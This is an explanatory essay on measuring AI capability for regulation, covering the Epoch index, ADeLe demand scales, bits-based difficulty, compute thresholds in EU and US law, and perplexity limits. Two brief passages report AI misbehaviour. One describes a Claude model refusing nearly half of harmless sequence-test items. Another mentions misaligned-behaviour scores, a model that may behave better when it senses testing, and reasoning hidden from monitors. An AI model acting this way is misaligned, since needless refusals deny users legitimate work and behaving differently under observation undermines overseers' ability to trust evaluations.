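The main objection to ECI is that it has no reference outside the benchmarks and models used to calculate it. Someone who doubts that a METR task takes two hours can ask another programmer to try it, but nobody can check an ECI score of 174 that way. In ECI, "general capability" is the single number that best accounts for scores on the benchmarks Epoch has chosen.

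New data can also change old scores, because Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. In its September data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0. In another Epoch table, they score 161.0 and 155.6, so the gap is 5.4 points instead of 7.5. A legal threshold of 162 would apply to Claude Fable 5 under the September data but not under the other table.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain. Most models score close to zero on a very hard one, so it is unclear whether the benchmark is slightly or far beyond them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. As stronger models take a benchmark, its estimated difficulty can change, and so can the index scores of models that took it earlier.

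The problem is worse for models far from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is more than the gap between the two anchors. If new data showed that the underlying gap between the anchors was 10 percent larger, but Fable 5.2's underlying lead over GPT-5 was unchanged, each point would stand for a larger difference and Fable 5.2's score would fall from 174 to about 172.

Applying the same method to different benchmarks also produces a different scale. Anthropic's internal version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used it in judging whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, the internal version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the internal and external data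 overlap too little.

Epoch AI accepts much of this objection. It calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves", warns that scores may shift slightly as new results arrive, and says it may revisit the anchors. But it argues that comparisons between models are still meaningful, and the 2025 paper includes several tests of how stable the results are.

Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress was 0.54 of the paper's units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95 percent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the estimates. A straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 percent fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

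Adding the sparse results from before 2023 had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 0.42 units a year. Some of that reduction may reflect slower progress in the early years. The tests support the trend better than any one model's score. Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a fault that they all share, such as a lack of realistic work.

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since revised Epoch's statistics by combining the scores with explicit prior assumptions, to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon raised a problem with perfect scores. A logistic curve reaches 100 percent only at infinite ability, so an analyst may clip a perfect score, replacing it with a slightly lower one. On the hard test in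 the worked example, a score of 99 percent corresponds to an ability of 4.3, and 99.9 percent to 5.5. Other benchmark results would reduce this difference in a full calculation, but the choice of clipping value can still matter.

Near-perfect scores also make the index's estimates less precise, though less so than perfect scores do. In a simplified model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates a hypothetical GPT-6 at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, from one benchmark score. If the score is 95 percent instead, the estimate becomes 176, give or take 4. ECI can stay useful after any one benchmark becomes too easy, but only if people keep making harder ones and testing enough models on them.

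The choice of benchmarks also affects which model comes out ahead. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If each model gets a single number, adding more programming benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses such differences by giving each model four abilities instead of one.

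Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, even though the questions stayed the same. A regulator that adopted the index would therefore need to fix the list of benchmarks and their weights, as statistical offices do with the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. When those offices change the basket, they can price the old and new baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. Epoch could similarly publish scores from both the old and new versions of the index whenever it changes the benchmarks or the method.

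## The case for scales built from what tasks demand

Epoch AI estimates how hard a benchmark is from AI systems' results, and METR estimates how hard a task is from how long people take to do it. Neither method explains why one task is harder than another. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and their colleagues want to start with that explanation by working out what tasks require, turning each requirement into a scale, and then testing AI systems on those scales. A tester could then place a new task on the scales before any system had tried it. The main papers on this approach all have Hernández-Orallo as an author, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is right.

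### Capability as a disposition

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare an AI system's capability to the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even when nothing is breaking it, because it would break if hit hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Measuring fragility means identifying the condition that triggers it, which is force, and finding how the chance of breaking rises as the force increases. On this view, a system's mathematical capability is how its chance of success changes as problems become more demanding.

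A benchmark average leaves those conditions out. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone without a thermometer who dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the tea's "temperature" is 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would usually get a higher score, but the number depends on which indicators happened to be available.

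Voudouris and colleagues make a related objection to indexes that infer difficulty from AI results alone, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. Two tasks can get the same difficulty score for unrelated reasons, and the calculation doesn't show how to write a third task of the same difficulty. They don't reject item response theory itself, since psychologists often combine it with a theory of what makes a task hard.

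The proposed procedure begins by defining the system under test. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the glass and box together are not. Similarly, testers need to specify whether they are testing a model alone or with its safety filters. They then propose which features of a task matter, measure those features before running the system, and vary them. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve showing how performance changes with these features, or a figure read from it, such as the longest calculation the system usually gets right.

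Scales built from what tasks demand could help regulators assess abilities that are too dangerous to test directly. Nobody can ethically ask an AI system to design a working virus to see whether it can. If harmless tasks made the same kinds of demands, testers could extrapolate from them, much as engineers use tests at safe loads to estimate when a material will fail. But reliable extrapolation requires a sound theory of what makes tasks difficult, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features make a maths problem hard for a language model.

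### The Lexile scale as a precedent

The Lexile reading scale, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as a precedent for time horizons, is also a precedent for demand scales. Its developer, MetaMetrics, uses a program to calculate a text's difficulty from sentence length and word frequency, without testing the text on children first. The developers set the scale by assigning about 200 to first-grade primers and about 1000 to an encyclopedia. Reading tests place each child on the same scale. A child should understand 75 percent of a text at their own level, 90 percent of one 250 points easier, and 50 percent of one 250 points harder.

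Lexile was a practical success. Many American states report reading results in Lexiles, and publishers print the values on books. It has done less well as a theory of what makes reading difficult. John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* and the children's book *Charlotte's Web* both score around 680, because Steinbeck's characters use short sentences and common words. The Common Core school standards therefore combine Lexile ranges for each stage of school with teachers' own judgement of a book's meaning and themes.

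Sentence length and word frequency predict difficulty well across thousands of ordinary texts, but they are only part of what makes a book hard. An editor could lower a book's score by splitting long sentences without making its ideas easier. A demand scale for AI could likewise measure something that usually accompanies difficulty rather than difficulty itself.

### How ADeLe works

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses many more features. Its method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, finding relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs.

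The other two scales cover factors that can distort a test. One measures how unusual a task is, since a system may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other measures volume, because ten easy sums that must all be right are harder than one, even though they don't require better arithmetic. The volume scale follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human working time, the sole basis of METR's time horizons, is one of the 18 demands here.

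Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5+" and gives three example tasks for each level. In one well-known psychological test, the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out of the room. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions on 18 scales by hand would be very expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample and then agreed on final levels. The rank correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale, where 1 would mean identical order. Zhou and colleagues point out that there are no true levels to compare with. The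 check shows that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way, but both could still be wrong about what makes a task hard.

To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They then fit a curve to the system's success rate at each level of demand and define its ability as the level where the curve crosses 50 percent, as METR does with task length. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

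That figure depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62 percent of the natural science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of every level 5 question, that percentage would fall below 40, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. New AI systems don't change the figure either, because the calculation uses only Llama's own results.

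The 18 abilities form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a task. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, a reason that a single index could not show. But a regulator who wanted a single limit would have to decide which of the 18 abilities count and how to combine them.

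The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the method, adds that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one. People who disagree about whether AI can reason may be using tests of different difficulty.

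### How well the scales predict success

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict which questions the model would get right. The program received only each question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard its answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions score 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted and actual rates of success.

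| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained on the full text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on the tasks left out, and its calibration was worse. The demand levels evidently capture something about difficulty that carries over to new tasks.

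Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for predictions about models such as GPT-4o, even on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on the tasks left out, so the 88 percent is probably not the share of predictions that were correct.

Good predictions are weaker evidence that the 18 scales are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predict about as well as the full set. The predictions also come from a program trained on each model's past results, and that program can use any pattern in the ratings, even if the steps on a scale are unequal. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every list of mental abilities reflects the culture that produced it.

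The questions are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the 2025 study, answered 84 percent of them correctly, and the strongest models had a fair chance of success even at level 5. Testers can add harder questions without changing the old levels, but someone would first have to define levels 6 and 7, because the rubrics put everything from level 5 upwards into one category.

### Levels anchored to the world's population

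ADeLe's rubrics leave open how much harder one level is than the next. As a rule of thumb, its designers assumed that each step up makes success ten times rarer among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to turn this into a definition:

L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the level of a task and p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B is 10 and 1 percent of people would succeed, L is −log₁₀(0.01), which is 2. A task that one person in 1,000 could do is at level 3, and one that one person in 100,000 could do is at level 5. "Level 3 in logical reasoning" would then have a meaning that doesn't depend on any AI system or benchmark. Elsewhere, the paper calibrates levels with a formula that adds half a level, which would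 put the 1 percent task at 2.5. The steps are the same size, but an official standard would have to choose one version.

The harder problem is finding p, because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used results from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades
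- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions designed for language models, with human success rates

They gave a language model each question, the success rate among the people who took it, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population. The model then estimated how many people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

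This extrapolation is the weakest step. Romero and colleagues tested it by giving five language models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the models' estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for simply reusing the subgroup's own success rates.

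On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so adjusting the rates with the language models made the order of difficulty less accurate. Even the good ICAR result covers only the step from part of a sample to the whole sample. Romero and colleagues had no data to check the much larger step to the rest of the world.

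Errors in p matter most for hard tasks. With a base of 10, estimating 53 percent instead of 50 percent changes the level by less than 0.03, while estimating 4 percent instead of 1 percent lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. Limits on advanced AI would mostly concern tasks that few people can do, where an error of a few percentage points can be larger than p.

The estimates also suggest that steps on different scales differ in size. Romero and colleagues calculated a base of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and 5.1 for knowledge. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would succeed on volume, compared with about one in 130 on knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, which means people would do about equally well at every level. For understanding other minds, the levels meant to be harder came out easier,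 probably because there were too few questions.

Romero and colleagues propose a separate base for each scale and some revised levels, which would make the scales comparable if the population estimates were sound. Until the scales are comparable, a system with an ability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in attention isn't necessarily better at knowledge than at attention in human terms.

### Difficulty in bits

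Scales anchored to human results stop working once no person can do the task. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) calculates difficulty from how much information it takes to describe the solution, without using human results. The test revives a 1998 design called the C-test. It asks a system to continue a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", whose rule might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

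A sequence's difficulty depends on the cheapest hint that lets a fixed language model, called the reference machine, continue it correctly:

difficulty = −log₂ P(hint) + log₂(steps)

P(hint) is the probability the reference machine assigns to the words of the hint after seeing the start of the sequence. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the machine processes to reach the answer. If the hint has a probability of one in 1,024 and the machine takes 256 steps, the difficulty is 10 + 8, or 18 bits. A solver that tried the most likely hints first would need up to about 2¹⁸ steps to find the answer, and each additional bit doubles that number. The calculated difficulty is an upper estimate, because there may always be an undiscovered hint that gives a lower one.

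Hernández-Orallo also rejects ambiguous sequences. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be c, if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times. It could also be d, if every letter after a appears twice.

Whoever writes a sequence starts from its rule, so a weak model can write questions that stronger models can't answer. A fast, cheap Gemini model wrote 151 sequences. Of these, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, and their difficulties ranged from 8 to 380 bits. Twelve other models then took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Counting the characters in each rule's original description gave −0.68, so the theory's measure of difficulty does better than a crude measure of length, but not by much.

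A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted curve passes through 50 percent. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the twelve, that is about 160 bits, which leaves plenty of room on the scale for better models. Ten of the twelve also have ECI scores, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.76.

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, on which 160 bits is twice 80, and checks this by changing the reference machine. If bits have a true zero, abilities measured under two reference machines should be proportional. Kelvin and Rankine temperatures are proportional in this way because both scales start at absolute zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros, so converting between them also means adding or subtracting 32.

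Abilities measured with three reference machines had correlations of at least 0.985. The offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, none significantly different from zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same sequence. A model with an ability of 100 bits under Qwen3-14B would have about 146 under Qwen3-8B, so anyone setting a limit in bits would have to specify the machine.

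Hernández-Orallo calls this "just an empirical check", and it has several weaknesses. Two of the twelve models have abilities near zero under every machine, which helps pull the fitted lines through the origin. Without them, the correlations are 0.94 to 0.98, and the offsets are still compatible with zero but much less certain. The factor of 1.46 also relies on extrapolation. The hardest sequence that Qwen3-8B could certify is at 190 bits, but the fitted curves put GPT-5.6-sol's ability under that machine at about 238 bits and the abilities of at least four other models above 190. The test so far covers only sequences, which are in English and mostly drawn from Western culture.

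Refusals also make it harder to tell which model's ability the test measures. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because cryptic sequences resemble attempts to bypass its safety filters. So Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused questions to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the replies. The ability recorded for Fable 5.1 is therefore that of the two models together.

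## The case for counting computing power or prediction error instead

Time horizons, benchmark indexes and demand scales all require someone to choose test tasks and defend the choice. A regulator could avoid this by using a quantity that engineers already know how to determine, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or how well the model predicts text. Both are proxies for capability: people measure them in its place because they are easier to measure and tend to rise and fall with it.

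### Counting operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A count of operations lies on a ratio scale, as mass does. For language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is roughly this size.

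The hardware provides a second estimate. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40 percent of that speed. Together they would do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the job in about 65 days. An auditor could compare these figures with the developer's records of chips and electricity, without testing the model.

The count still needs a precise definition of what is being counted. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only that fraction. Laws also differ on which computation counts. The EU's AI Act includes the computation spent on generating artificial training data. California's law lists the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but doesn't mention artificial data. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations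 on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on having another model write the training text, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the EU's law and perhaps only 9 × 10²⁵ under California's.

### What the laws attach to the count

| Law | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. |
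| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report on the model before release and report serious safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | Similar duties on transparency, safety and reporting. |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers. |

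The Illinois law is the newest of the state laws. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it was the first to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All four laws subject models above the threshold to disclosure and oversight but don't ban them. In Europe, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

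The federal government has not chosen a compute figure. An executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A draft federal bill would set it at 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributes the draft to Anthropic and objects that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

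### What a fixed count buys

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) finds that laws around the world assume larger training runs are the way to more capable AI. Compute thresholds rest on that assumption, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the European threshold.

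Another analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, puts the gain ten times higher. A critic replied that the result depends on including Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The critic expected that excluding such models would give a result close to earlier estimates. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since one can track how fast the most efficient methods improve or how little computation a later developer needs to match an earlier model. A regulator who wants to know how long a threshold will remain useful needs the second measure.

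Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, also changes how capable a model is at a given training count. Computation at run time does too, but the training count doesn't include it. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, it does a hundred times as much computation on the question, but its training count is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

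The most direct evidence against the American thresholds came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that were the most capable available. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own can miss strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and expects the lower figure to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

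Sacks, by contrast, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Other companies may use ten times as much computation as Anthropic, or his estimate may be too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because most developers keep their counts secret.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy, but says policies based on it still have advantages that many alternatives lack, and recommends reviewing the measures periodically. One advantage is that a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. A small company can also tell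 at once that a compute-based law doesn't apply to it.

This is a good defence of having a compute line, but a weaker defence of setting it at 10²⁶. If the filter selects a harmless model, someone runs an unnecessary test, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody is obliged to look. Lowering the line from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains if efficiency improves sixfold each year, and less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold. A fixed line will also select more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Crowell cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The European approach handles both problems better, because officials can add a model that the count misses and developers can contest one that it wrongly includes.

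### How perplexity works

The other proxy measures what training achieved instead of how much work it took. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure how well it has learned, a tester runs it on text it has not seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for that token is −ln p. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all n tokens:

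perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Its perplexity is also 4 if it gives half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. Researchers often report the average loss instead, also called log-perplexity.

A model's perplexity depends on the text. Suppose a model gives each token of a nursery rhyme a probability of 1/2 and each digit of a random telephone number a probability of 1/10. Its perplexity is 2 on the rhyme and 10 on the number. More training might lower its perplexity on the rhyme, but not on the number, because the digits are random. Every kind of text has a lowest achievable perplexity, and nobody knows exactly what it is for ordinary prose or computer code.

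Perplexity per token also depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "sunset" a probability of 1/64. The first treats it as a single token, so its perplexity is 64. The second splits it into "sun" and "set", each with a probability of 1/8, so its perplexity is 8. The second model looks far better, although both predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens removes the difference. Both models then have a perplexity of 2 per letter, since 64 is 2⁶.

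### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most methods for building AI systems use intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can assign short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If he is right, perplexity tracks progress in the process that other methods build on.

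Prediction error also covers a wide range of text in one number, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. The calculation involves no random choice of words, so repeating it on the same text gives practically the same answer.

Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures on 22 November 2026. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 as log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

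Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Pachocki's essay suggests basing such limits on loss and other measurements. Companies would adopt the same limits, and each would promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

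OpenAI's data on 13 models show why one might want this measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In 2025 Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, but Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that it isn't.

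The earlier, flatter part of the curve is a problem for the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same log-perplexity, though they were released nearly three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than better prediction, chiefly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

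The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software and acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Newer models also train on more code, which could make them look better on this sample.

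### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, gives Kaplan's figures for both companies, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

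| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
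| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude's loss of 0.237 therefore does not show that it predicts better than a GPT model with a loss of 0.876. Measuring every model's loss on the same text would solve this, but only while that text stayed out of every company's training data.

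Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. Anthropic's August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. These scores come from a competitor's private index, but o1 scores 143 on the public index, almost the same as Anthropic's figure.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse with little harm to the finished product, since customers don't choose a product for its low loss. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more intensive reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

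Kaplan treats this as preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has contrary evidence that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that finding but considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. As an alternative, he proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

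Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* implies that a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the public index from its release date and its log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in how the models split up text. At the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52 percent (95 percent range, 35 to 75 percent) of the rate for the best open models.

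Ivanov got much the same result with web pages, code and other text, which makes the worry about code in OpenAI's data less serious. The result may not apply to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit made their developers put all their effort into reinforcement learning. But halving the pace would still be a considerable effect, and Ivanov notes that it might even be the right amount.

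### Measurement error and proxy error

From 1910 until the late 1940s, Britain taxed cars by a proxy for engine power. The rating was the square of the cylinder's diameter in inches, times the number of cylinders, divided by 2.5. An engine with four three-inch cylinders was rated at 14.4 horsepower, regardless of its stroke length or running speed. Anyone could check the figure with a ruler. The formula estimated power reasonably well when engineers devised it, but engines improved and the formula stayed the same. In the 1920s Alvis sold a sports car called the 12/50, named for its 12 taxable horsepower and the 50 that the engine actually produced.

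The ruler's tiny error mattered far less than the error in inferring power from the diameter. Training compute has the same problem. If a developer's count is 30 percent too low, efficiency gains of sixfold a year match that error in about two and a half months, so a more careful count would do little to improve the line as a guide to capability. Anthropic reports loss to three decimal places, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss and are more than ten points apart in capability.

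The errors to include in the stated uncertainty depend on the measurand, the quantity being measured. If a law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, only the error in the count affects whether a model is covered. If someone uses the count to infer how capable a model is, the uncertainty must also include the much larger error of that inference. Averaging repeated measurements won't remove this error because it isn't random. Better methods keep raising the capability that models can reach below a fixed compute threshold.

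The relation between proxy and capability can also change abruptly. According to METR's analysis, as 机器之心 reports it, OpenAI's loss began falling faster, but the Epoch index did not speed up as much. If loss falls seven times as fast while the index rises at its old rate, each drop of a hundredth of a point in loss corresponds to a seventh of the earlier gain in the index.

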